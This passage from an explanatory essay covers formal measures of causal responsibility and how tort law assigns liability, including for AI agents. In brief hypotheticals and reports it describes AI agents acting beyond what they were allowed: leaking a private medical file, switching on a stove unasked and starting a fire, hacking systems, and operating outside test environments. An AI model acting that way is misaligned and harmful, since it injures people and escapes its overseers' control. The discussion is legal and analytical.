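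If *n* agents all act and any one of them would have been enough to cause the harm, we have to remove the other *n* − 1 before the remaining one becomes decisive. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/*n*. The match and the lightning each have a degree of 1/2. If the forest had been so wet that it took both to start the fire, each would have a degree of 1.

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. The degrees of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election add up to 6. In the simple model of D's accident, A, B and C each have a degree of 1, so a court that divided the damages in proportion to these degrees would make B pay a third. The degrees also depend on which scenarios we allow. With car E on the road, A's braking has a degree of 1 if we allow the scenario in which E brakes and B does not react. If we reject that scenario as too abnormal, we have to suppose that E doesn't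 brake, and A's degree falls to 1/2.

The formula also dilutes responsibility as more agents take part. Suppose 100 AI agents each post a copy of the same private medical file on a public website, where one copy would have been enough to expose the patient. Each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/100. With 200 agents, it would be 1/200. This is useful to engineers because the system can do without a component that has a low degree of responsibility. It is a much less attractive measure of wrongdoing, because each agent did the same thing it would have done alone. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often rejects such dilution, and that a court may let the victim collect the full amount from whichever wrongdoer can pay.

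Part of the problem is deciding what to count as one act. If one company deployed all 100 agents with the same instructions, an investigator can treat the deployment as a single act with a degree of responsibility of 1. This approach does not help if 100 companies each deployed one agent.

Under the usual formula, an agent can even dilute its own responsibility. In the earlier example of the assassin with two chances to poison the water, someone who would have tried only once has a degree of responsibility of 1. Someone who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because there is one more action to change, so the more determined assassin is rated less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of the count, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also count every cause an agent took part in, not only the one that gives it the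 highest score. One five-card game that ended in a draw had 19 combinations of causes and contingencies, and as they used more of this information, most of the responsibility shifted from one player to the other.

Halpern has considered other formulas. One is 1/2^*k*, which dilutes responsibility faster and gives each voter in the 11–0 election only 1/32. Another gives more weight to larger contributions, but it does not always assign them more responsibility. Chockler and Halpern describe one person who dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another who dumps 100. The porch collapses because it can bear only 999 pounds. They give each person a degree of 1/2 and suggest weights as a way to assign more to the first. By their own definition, though, each has a degree of 1, since the porch would have held if either had stayed away. The weighted formula also gives both a degree of 1.

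### What the agent believed

Calculating a degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. They multiply the probability of each situation the agent thought possible by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, then add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which. The one who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. If each thought all the rifles equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

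Judging blame only by what an agent actually believed would reward ignorance. If a drug's side effects kill a patient, a doctor who had never heard of them has a degree of blame of 0. If the side effects were well documented, a lawyer could argue for using the beliefs the doctor *should* have had, which would make the degree of blame much higher. Chockler and Halpern add that using the doctor's beliefs after the death would give a different result again, and that legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs.

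Degree of blame also depends on which act we are judging. In the invented figures used earlier, one false braking had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to an injury like D's. Someone who knew this and made car A brake once for nothing would have a degree of blame of 0.0002. If the fleet brakes for nothing 10,000 times a year, the probability of at least one such injury in a year is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^10,000, or about 0.86. If the developer knew these figures or should have known them when it released the software, its degree of blame for at least one such injury in a year is also about 0.86.

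*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) looks at two other ways to take beliefs into account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider whether agents thought they could have made the outcome less likely. This can leave nobody responsible. Suppose all ten marksmen have live bullets, and each is certain that the others will shoot. None of them believes that holding fire would make the prisoner less likely to die.

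Braham and van Hees instead consider whether agents thought they could have made their own act less likely to be the cause. Beckers responds with an example in which a bomb will explode with a probability of 0.6, depending on what one assassin does. A second assassin can turn on a switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of how the bomb is wired, turning on the switch also lowers the probability that the second assassin's choice causes the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4, so turning it on is the right thing to do by Braham and van Hees's standard.

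Beckers therefore combines the two. An agent is responsible for an outcome that its act caused if it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. It is also responsible if it believed that some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made its own act less likely to be the cause. All ten marksmen meet the second condition. B meets neither, because B didn't know about D and had no reason to think that stopping put a cyclist at risk. C almost certainly knew that putting the phone away would make an accident less likely, and so meets the first.

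Beckers also disagrees with Halpern about causation, partly because of a case that involves a policy. In the earlier story of the prisoner, one person loads a gun that a colleague never fires, and someone else shoots the prisoner. If the shooter fires only because the colleague does not, the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition again counts the loading as part of a cause, while the counterfactual NESS definition, which Beckers prefers, does not.

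Beckers assumes that an AI system controls its actions whenever its program is running correctly. This is a low standard, and Beckers treats responsibility in this sense as weaker than blame. Car A could meet the standard if its software estimated the risks of braking and of driving on.

Beckers's degree of responsibility is the amount by which the act raised the probability of the outcome, in the agent's view, plus the amount by which it raised the probability that the agent would be the cause, weighted by a constant α. When each marksman is certain that the others will fire and hit, and their bullets strike together, the first term is 0 and the second is α. Each marksman's degree is therefore α whether there are ten of them or a thousand, while Chockler and Halpern's formula would give 1/10 or 1/1,000. Beckers's measure limits the dilution of responsibility, but it requires someone to choose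 a value for α.

### Sharing the cost

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, which makes them awkward for dividing a bill. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides a total exactly. If players join a group one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when that player joins, taken over all possible orders. When the players are the winning voters in an election, each gets 1/11 after an 11–0 result and 1/6 after a 6–5 result. Chockler and Halpern thought the Shapley value might help to distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election from a winning voter in a 100–99 election, both of whom have a degree of responsibility of 1. The first voter's Shapley value is 1 and the second's is 1/100.

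*How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies the Shapley value to sequential harms, in which each act adds damage that could not have occurred without the acts before it. Suppose car A's braking injures its own passenger, at a cost of $10,000. B's hard stop breaks $20,000 of a customer's glassware in B's car, and D's injury costs $70,000. We then ask how much damage each group would have done if only its members had acted as they did. A alone would have done $10,000 of damage, and A and B together $30,000. A and C without B would still have done only $10,000, because C would have had no stopped car to swerve around. Any group without A would have done no damage.

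The three parties can join in six orders. The table shows what each adds, in thousands of dollars.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.333 | 33.333 | 23.333 |

A therefore bears $43,333, B $33,333 and C $23,333. A quicker way to get the same result is to divide the cost of each stage equally among everyone who had acted by then. A pays for the passenger, A and B each pay half the cost of the glassware, and A, B and C each pay a third of the cost of D's injury.

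This is unfair to B, who kept a safe distance, stopped for the car ahead and now owes $10,000 more than the driver who was looking at a phone. The formula includes B's place in the chain but not how B drove. Under equal division, someone earlier in the chain can never pay less than someone later, however carefully the earlier person behaved.

Dehez and Ferey designed their game for wrongdoers, so B arguably should not be a player. If we treat B's stop as a predictable effect of A's braking, whoever answers for car A pays the first $30,000 and splits the cost of D's injury with C. A's side owes $65,000 and C owes $35,000. This split still treats the false braking and the phone use as equally bad.

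A weighted Shapley value can take fault into account by dividing the cost of each stage in proportion to weights. Suppose a court decides that C was twice as much at fault as the company behind car A, and that B was not at fault. With weights of 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, A's side pays $53,333, B pays nothing and C pays $46,667. Courts that compare the parties' fault use percentages, but applying the same 1:2 ratio to the whole $100,000 would charge C $66,667, including $20,000 for the passenger and the glassware, which C did nothing to harm. Under the weighted Shapley value, C pays only for damage to which C contributed.

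However, the calculation doesn't determine the weights. Someone has to set them by comparing a driver's carelessness with a company's decision to release imperfect software, which are very different kinds of fault. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, its weight might be 0. In that case, nobody at fault would have contributed to the first two losses, and a system based purely on fault would leave the passenger and the owner of the glassware to bear them.

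Each party's share also depends on how many players are counted. Suppose we leave B out and give everyone else equal weights, but count the developer of car A's software and the taxi company that operates the car as separate players. The developer, the taxi company and C then each pay a third of the cost of D's injury, so C's share falls from $35,000 to $23,333 even though C's driving is the same. Listing more parties had a similar effect on the user's rating in Carro and Lagnado's study. A court could avoid this by setting one weight for the false braking and dividing it between the two companies.

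## When does someone else's reaction end the first actor's liability?

A court has to decide who is liable for D's injury before it divides the cost. In English and American law, a claim like D's usually rests on *negligence*, which means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. D would first have to show that the company behind car A was careless, perhaps because it released braking software it knew was unreliable. D would then have to meet two separate causation requirements, as Moore (2024) explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

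Liability requires both *cause in fact* and *proximate cause*. Courts normally use the but-for test for cause in fact, and Car A's braking passes it. Proximate cause is the legal limit on which consequences of a careless act a person is liable for. Without some limit, liability would extend almost indefinitely. Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up to commit murder. The doctor's carelessness is a but-for cause of the victim's death, but the doctor is not liable for it.

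A *superseding cause* is a later act or event that ends the first actor's liability. Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a California jury instruction with notes, quotes a definition under which a superseding cause relieves the first actor of liability even if their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. So a company could admit that its car helped cause an injury and still owe nothing if there was a superseding cause.

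### From a firework to a flood

In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small gunpowder firework, into a crowded marketplace. Willis threw it away from himself and his neighbour. It landed near a trader named Ryal, who threw it on to protect his goods, and it exploded in Scott's face and put out one of his eyes. The court still held Shepherd liable. Casebriefs' *Scott v. Shepherd*, a summary for law students, draws from the case the rule that anyone who does an unlawful act counts as the doer of all that follows. Taken literally, that rule has no limit. A narrower reading is that Shepherd was liable because Willis and Ryal were only defending themselves and their goods from a danger he had created. B's stop was the same kind of reaction.

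The English Court of Appeal used directness as a kind of limit on liability in *Re Polemis* (1921). Viscount Simonds retells the facts in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). Dock workers let a rope catch some boards, and one fell into a ship's hold. It struck a spark, the spark lit petrol vapour and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that people could reasonably have expected a falling board to cause some damage, but not a spark. The firm that had chartered the ship was responsible for the dock workers, and the court held it liable for the fire because the fire was a *direct* result of their carelessness.

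Seven years later, the highest court of New York decided the most famous American case on the subject. A man carrying a parcel jumped onto a moving train, and two railway guards helped him aboard. They dislodged the parcel, which contained fireworks but was wrapped in newspaper. It exploded on the rails, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. She had won in the lower courts, but lost this appeal by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo (1928), in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, reasoned that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel, but not her, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone so far away. On this view, a person owes a duty of care only to people whom a reasonable person would see as at risk. Cardozo therefore did not decide the question of proximate cause, though lawyers often cite the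 case for it.

Judge Andrews, who dissented, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that proximate cause sets the limit. In an example he borrowed, a driver carelessly hits a car that, unknown to the driver, is full of dynamite. The explosion kills a pedestrian nearby and cuts an office worker a block away. Ten blocks away, a startled nursemaid drops a baby. Andrews agreed that the baby could not recover damages, but because the injury was too remote, not because the driver owed the baby no care. He listed considerations for judges, such as whether the sequence was natural and continuous and how far away the harm was, and admitted that no fixed rules existed. Mrs Palsgraf had been standing perhaps 25 or 30 feet from an explosion, which he thought close enough.

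*Polemis* lasted 40 years, until the 1961 case known as the *Wagon Mound*. The defendants had spilled furnace oil into a bay, where it caught fire and damaged a dock. The trial judge found that they could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. But the oil had also fouled the dock's slipways, and because this was direct damage, they were liable under *Polemis* for the fire as well. On appeal from Australia, the Privy Council in London declared *Polemis* bad law and rejected the negligence claim. Simonds wrote that defendants should answer only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. He thought it unjust that a slight lapse with trivial foreseeable results should make someone liable for every grave result that nobody could foresee. He also imagined a careless act that does the same unforeseeable damage to two people but some foreseeable damage to only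 one of them. Under *Polemis*, that person could recover for all of their damage, while the other would get nothing.

*Kinsman* (1964) involved a longer chain. On the night of 21 January 1959, ice piled up against the *Shiras*, a ship moored for the winter on the Buffalo River. Judge Friendly (1964), in *Petitions of the Kinsman Transit Company*, describes what followed:

- At about 10:40 pm the *Shiras* broke loose. A mooring post that the dock's operator, Continental Grain, had not properly built or inspected had pulled out of the ground. The ship's watchman had not readied the anchors, and they jammed when he tried to drop them.
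- At about 10:48 a warning reached the crew of the city's lift bridge, three miles downstream of the dock. Raising the bridge took little more than two minutes, but one operator was probably still in a tavern and the next had not yet arrived.
- At about 11:00 the *Shiras* hit a second ship, the *Tewksbury*, and set it adrift too.
- At 11:17 the *Tewksbury* crashed into the bridge. The two ships wedged there and dammed the river, and water and ice flooded property nearly three miles upstream.

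Kinsman, which owned the *Shiras*, and Continental argued that the city's failure to raise the bridge freed them from liability for what happened there. Judge Friendly disagreed, reasoning that someone whose negligence sets a dangerous force in motion does not escape liability just because another person negligently fails to stop it. He called the idea that only the last wrongful act can be a cause "as faulty in logic as it is wanting in fairness".

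Liability for the flood was harder to decide, because almost nobody would have predicted a flood from a badly built mooring post. Friendly still held Continental liable, along with Kinsman and the city, because the damage came from the same forces that made care necessary (the current, the ice and the mass of the ship) and was of the same general kind as the damage one would expect. A colleague who dissented on this point compared the events to a Rube Goldberg cartoon and wrote that no bridge builder would think of a bridge as a potential dam.

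Friendly did accept that liability has a limit. He thought few judges would have made any of the three parties pay if the loss of the bridge had delayed a doctor and a patient had died. Syfert's *Kinsman Transit Co. v. City of Buffalo* records that in 1968 the same court refused claims for economic losses the disaster had caused other businesses.

### Three tests for the same accident

These cases set out three rival tests, and D could probably recover from the company behind car A under any of them if the company was negligent.

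Under the *direct consequence* test of *Polemis*, even a long chain is direct unless a special kind of event breaks it between the act and the harm. B and C both reacted to a stopping car, so the company is liable even if D's injury was very surprising. Its liability is less certain if "direct" has a narrower meaning. In 1933 the House of Lords explained *Polemis* as a case about "immediate physical consequences", and an injury that resulted from two drivers' reactions might not qualify. Simonds could not see why the law should distinguish physical consequences from others, or where it would draw the line.

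*Foreseeability* does not require the company to have predicted C's phone or D's route. Cardozo accepted that an accident may happen in an unexpected way, as long as the possibility of an accident was clear. Drivers learn to keep their distance because the car in front may stop suddenly. A cyclist beside a line of traffic is well within the range of apparent danger, while a person ten blocks away who falls off a ladder at the sound of the crash is outside it. There is still the difficulty noted earlier that an injury like D's is unlikely after any single false braking but predictable across a large fleet.

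Moore objects that the foreseeability test often repeats the negligence inquiry. If the company was negligent because it should have foreseen injuries to other road users, those injuries were foreseeable by definition. The test adds something only when the harm that occurred differs from the harm that made the act careless, and in that case it would be better to compare the two harms directly.

That comparison is the *harm within the risk* test, which the American Law Institute adopted in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or another person's independent act is also a cause in fact. Suppose someone drops a can of nitroglycerine. It doesn't explode, but it cuts a bystander's toe, and the bystander bleeds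 to death. Dropping the can was careless because of the risk of an explosion, so the death falls outside that risk.

Braking for no reason is dangerous because the vehicles behind may collide or swerve, as happened when D was injured. C's carelessness does not change this, since drivers who follow too closely are a large part of the danger. Suppose instead that C stops in time and everyone drives on a minute late. A tree then falls on B's car, which would otherwise already have passed. The false braking is a but-for cause of B's injury, but it was careless for reasons unrelated to falling trees. The direct consequence test also rules out liability for B's injury, because it treats an extraordinary coincidence as breaking the chain of causation.

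Moore points out that how a harm came about makes no difference under the harm-within-the-risk test. In one example, a man lights a bomb beside a prison wall, knowing it will kill a guard on the other side. The fuse goes out after he leaves. A stranger finds the bomb and relights it for fun, and the guard dies. The bomber foresaw exactly this harm, but under the usual rules the stranger's act ends the bomber's responsibility for the death.

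Moore also thinks the test is hard to reconcile with the rule that a wrongdoer must take the victim as he finds him. Under that rule, if D had an extremely rare bone disease and died from an impact that would only have bruised anyone else, A's company and C would be liable for the death. Friendly saw less of a conflict because he thought harm of the same general sort as the risk was enough for liability, even when its extent was unforeseeable.

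### Acts that break the chain

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, gives the best-known account of which events break a causal chain. In their view, a free, deliberate and informed human act becomes the cause of what follows, and earlier events become background. An abnormal coincidence, such as a falling tree, has the same effect.

Moore lists the conditions under which Anglo-American courts treat a later human act as ending the first actor's liability. The later actor must be a responsible person who acts for reasons the first actor did not supply, and whose act contributes significantly to the harm. The act must be a voluntary movement, free from threats, natural necessity and the pressure of legal duty. It must also be seriously blameworthy, which usually means the person intended the harm. Recklessness is sometimes enough, but ordinary negligence is not.

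C's conduct has two parts, and neither meets all the conditions. The swerve was close to a reflex, and C had perhaps half a second to choose between B's car and the space beside it. Looking at the phone was voluntary but only negligent toward D. The company behind car A therefore remains liable. If C had recognised D as an enemy and used the confusion to run D down, the company's liability would probably end, even though the braking and the injury would have been the same.

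Three kinds of reaction generally leave the first actor liable:

- **Reflexes and self-protection.** Willis and Ryal did not break the chain by throwing the squib, and neither did B by stopping.
- **Rescue.** Suppose a passer-by runs into the road to help D and another car hits the passer-by. The rescuer acted deliberately, but danger invites rescue, and the rescuer did not intend any harm. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts an earlier ruling in a dispute with a taxi company, in which it held that the company's duty to a man named Yusuf extended to Garcia, who had come to his rescue.
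- **Acts the defendant had a duty to guard against.** In 1999 the House of Lords considered the suicide of a prisoner whom the police knew to be at risk. The police admitted negligence but argued that his own deliberate act had broken the chain. The judges disagreed, because preventing that act was the point of the duty.

The Restatement reaches the same result without a special exception. A lower court in the Colorado case reasoned that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected. Under this approach, deliberate acts end liability less often than under Hart and Honoré's principle. For example, a taxi company that had good reason to expect thefts of unlocked taxis might still be liable when a thief steals one and hits a pedestrian, even though the thief acted freely.

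Responsibility can also pass to someone else by agreement. Friendly discusses a tug that negligently rammed a barge. The man in charge of the barge later failed to check it for damage before letting workers load it with coal, and the coal was lost. The tug's owner did not have to pay for the coal. Suppose the developer warns the taxi company about the false braking, and the taxi company takes over all responsibility for keeping its cars off the road until it installs a fix. If the company then sends car A out without the fix, its failure could be a superseding cause that frees the developer from liability.

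### From all or nothing to percentages

Courts once had strong reasons to look for a single responsible party. Under the old common law, victims who were even slightly negligent recovered nothing. Friendly says judges softened this rule with the doctrine of *last clear chance*, which let a negligent victim recover if the defendant had the final opportunity to prevent the accident. Both rules came from the belief that only the last negligent act could be a legal cause. Applied to D's accident, that belief would make C solely liable.

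*Comparative fault* lets courts divide liability by percentage instead of making these choices. A British statute of 1911 divided the damages from ship collisions in proportion to fault, and most American states adopted some form of comparative fault for accidents generally in the second half of the twentieth century. A jury that thinks C behaved much worse than the company behind car A can give C the larger share, rather than freeing the company or treating the two alike. If D was also careless, perhaps by riding without lights at night, the jury can reduce D's damages instead of refusing the claim. In the prisoner's case, the House of Lords held the police liable but halved the damages because the prisoner was partly responsible for his own death.

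Courts therefore have less need to call ordinary negligence a superseding cause, but the doctrine has survived. The US Supreme Court held in 1996 that it still applies in maritime cases, even though courts now divide damages by fault in those cases. A Kentucky appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Moore, upheld the dismissal of a claim against Wilma Cornett. The court found that any negligence on her part was too remote, because two later and unrelated events of "superseding negligence" accounted for all of the plaintiffs' injuries.

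The percentages of fault determine how the wrongdoers share the cost, and a separate rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Suppose D's injury costs $70,000, and a jury finds C twice as much at fault as the company behind car A. The company's share is $23,333 and C's is $46,667. If liability is only *several*, D can collect no more than each party's share, and gets $23,333 if C has no money or insurance. If it is *joint and several*, D can collect all $70,000 from the company, which may then try to recover $46,667 from C. This rule moves the risk that C cannot pay from the injured cyclist to a company that was one-third at fault. American states differ on which rule applies, and some use a mixture.

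Under joint and several liability, it therefore matters again whether an act was a superseding cause. If C's conduct supersedes the braking, the company pays nothing, but otherwise even a small percentage of fault could leave it paying all the damages.

*Kinsman* shows how a court can deal with a party that does not pay its full share. For the harm that innocent people suffered at the bridge, Friendly kept the trial judge's equal division among Kinsman, Continental and the city. Maritime law capped Kinsman's liability at roughly the value of its ship and freight, about $77,000, so Friendly split the shortfall equally between the other two. He also considered treating the mooring of the ship as one source of harm and the bridge as another, which would have made the city pay half and Kinsman and Continental a quarter each, but he decided against it, partly because nobody had argued the point.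 As with the Shapley value, the shares depended on how the court counted the contributors.

### Is proximate cause policy in disguise?

Andrews wrote in *Palsgraf* that when the law declines to trace events beyond a certain point, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." The *legal realists*, American scholars influential in the 1920s and 1930s, turned this into a general criticism. Leon Green and Henry Edgerton argued that judges first weigh matters such as deterrence and fairness to decide who ought to pay, then call the result "proximate cause".

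Some old rules fit this description. Moore mentions a New York rule for railways whose sparks burned down a town. The railway had to pay only for the houses that the sparks lit directly, not for those the fire then spread to. The justification was that full liability might ruin a young industry. The same rule would protect the company behind car A from any claim by D, because car A directly affected only B.

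Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, discuss a 1928 case in which Markowitz sold a rifle to a minor and a boy later lost the sight in his left eye. The court used a test devised by Harvard professor Joseph Beale, which ends liability when the defendant's force "has come to rest in a position of apparent safety". Beale had written that if an explosive passes to an adult and then to a child, the original supplier is not liable for what the child does with it. The case was almost identical to Beale's example, yet the court held Markowitz liable for $23,000. Green pointed out the inconsistency, which suggests that something other than the test decided the case.

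Wright (2001), in *Causation in the law*, reports that some critics would abandon talk of causation and apply social policy directly, some would redefine causation in terms of policy, and others would keep the word as useful rhetoric. Honoré illustrates the first approach with a driver who injures a pedestrian, whom a hospital then treats wrongly. These critics would ask whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of its mistakes, rather than whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the causal chain.

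Honoré replies that people limit responsibility similarly outside the law, where nobody is deciding who should pay. If we credited every necessary contributor equally, a student's success in an exam would belong as much to the student's parents, teachers and doctor as to the student. These limits give people a sense that their achievements and failures are their own. The critics answer that a way of picking out causes may be good for explaining events but poor for assigning liability, especially when a moment's carelessness leads to enormous losses.

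Moore objects to the realists on different grounds. If tort law exists to make people repair harm they have wrongfully caused, an open-ended balance of social interests cannot identify who owes the repair. This objection has little force against someone who thinks tort law exists mainly to prevent accidents cheaply. Knobe and Shapiro take a middle position based on psychological research like the causal selection studies described earlier. If ordinary causal judgment already depends partly on norms, a judge who takes norms into account may be using the everyday idea of a cause rather than hiding a policy decision.

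The main tests agree on D's accident, so policy matters fairly little there. It matters more for distant harms such as the flood in *Kinsman*. Friendly openly said that courts may extend liability further than they did a century earlier as insurance becomes more common, and he thought it fairer for Buffalo's taxpayers to share the losses than for the flood's victims to bear them alone. His dissenting colleague replied that a city's ability to pay was no reason to make it liable.

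## Can an AI system's own choice break the legal chain?

A superseding act normally comes from a responsible person. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. This might suggest that nothing it does can free the people behind it from liability.

However, Hart and Honoré thought that an abnormal coincidence also breaks a causal chain, and a coincidence doesn't have to be a person's act. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the example of an AI agent that controls the devices in a home. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove, which ignites something nearby, and the fire injures the resident. Suppose the resident never mentioned the stove, and neither the developer nor the seller saw such behaviour in testing. If a court treats the agent's action like the falling tree in the previous section, the resident recovers nothing.

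A company can therefore argue either that the agent itself was responsible for the harm or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The first argument has had little success, but the second is much harder to dismiss.

### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The chatbot was wrong, and the airline refused the discount. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, recounts the case and reports no example of a defendant succeeding with such an argument.

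Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, people and companies that build, alter or use an AI system can't defend themselves in court by arguing that it did the damage on its own. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the state Assembly approved the final version of the bill that enacted this rule, AB 316, by 78 votes to 0. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

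The ban is narrow. In June 2025 two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or to other people's fault. The Senate amended the bill that September. The final text lets defendants raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Victims still have to prove every part of their case.

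In D's accident, AB 316 would stop the company behind car A from arguing that the software braked by its own choice. The company could still argue that its engineers had taken reasonable care, or that most of the fault was C's. It presumably could not ask the jury to assign a percentage of fault to the software, which is neither a person nor an entity that could pay.

It may be hard to separate the argument that California bars from the ones it allows. A defendant cannot use as a defence that the software acted on its own, but part of a defence can be that no reasonable engineer would have expected it to act as it did. The same expert could testify in support of both arguments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), written before the amendment, quotes another committee's view that the bill was meant to bar the claim that an AI had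 acted unforeseeably. That view is hard to reconcile with the amended text.

Federal officials also reject the idea that an AI agent is an independent actor, and they want to rely on existing law. At an event in September 2026, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson criticised humanlike descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him comparing agents to tools and saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody asks what to do about the tool. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments.

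Ferguson's comparison works best when the tool did what someone told it to do, which the stove agent did not. It also does not settle whether the maker or the user should be responsible for the tool. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC action against Rytr, whose writing software could produce fake reviews, because he thought it wrong to penalise a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose product. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety depends on making "the creators" liable. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing law does not settle whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is to blame.

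Criminal law has a larger gap. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that no human meant it to enter, there may be nobody with the required intent. Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. The agent's choice would then protect the people behind it, even though the law never treats the agent as responsible.

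Two proposals in Congress would close part of the gap. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would make developers liable for harm no matter how careful they had been.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

In a negligence case about the stove, the resident's lawyer would say that a badly controlled home agent may start a fire. But the developer's lawyer would say that nobody had predicted the particular sequence of inputs and outputs that led this agent to turn on this stove.

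Several legal scholars favour the general description. Abungu reports that Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch takes a similar view of the category of harm, and argues that negligence law needs targeted refinements for AI rather than an overhaul. On either view, the developer of the stove agent couldn't use the strangeness of the software's reasoning as a defence.

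Abungu agrees but thinks the most urgent problem comes earlier in the case. In an American negligence claim, foreseeability can affect whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. Weil's proposal concerns proximate cause. In states where judges examine foreseeability closely to decide whether a duty exists, a claim can fail before a jury considers what the developer did.

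Abungu proposes that courts accept, as a general rule, that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (pursuing something their makers or users did not want), malfunction or misuse. Under this rule, the developer of the stove agent would owe the resident a duty of care. The resident would still have to show that the developer had been careless, perhaps by letting the agent switch on a stove while nobody was awake. The court would also examine the facts closely before finding proximate cause. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury and to agents that work with little or no human oversight.

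The justification is that developers cause much of the unpredictability themselves. They make what Abungu calls *abstraction choices*, preferring designs that perform well over designs that people can interpret and predict. On this view, it would be unfair for them to escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability.

This argument is strongest when a more predictable design was available, such as a simple timer that could have run the stove safely. But no developer yet knows how to build a fully interpretable agent with the abilities of a modern language model, so developers don't always have a working alternative to an opaque system. Connecting an opaque system to a stove could itself be careless, but the company that sold the home system may have made that choice, while Abungu's proposal is aimed at the developer.

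### Liability without carelessness

A broad view of foreseeability doesn't help a victim if everyone behind the agent took reasonable care. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product, avoids this problem for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injury. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

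The directive's preamble comes close to answering the question about unforeseen choices. It states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers keep one defence based on ignorance, which applies if they can prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

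Victims of complex products often cannot show what went wrong inside them, so the directive also makes proof easier:

- If a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If a product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
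- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, that act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defect in car A was a cause of D's injury, D could collect full damages from the car's manufacturer despite the role of C's phone, and the manufacturer could then pursue C under national law. The court can still reduce the damages if D was partly at fault.

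A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault, including those suing businesses that use AI. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend mostly on each member state's law.

### A jury divides the fault

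American juries have begun to divide responsibility between drivers and the makers of automated systems. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

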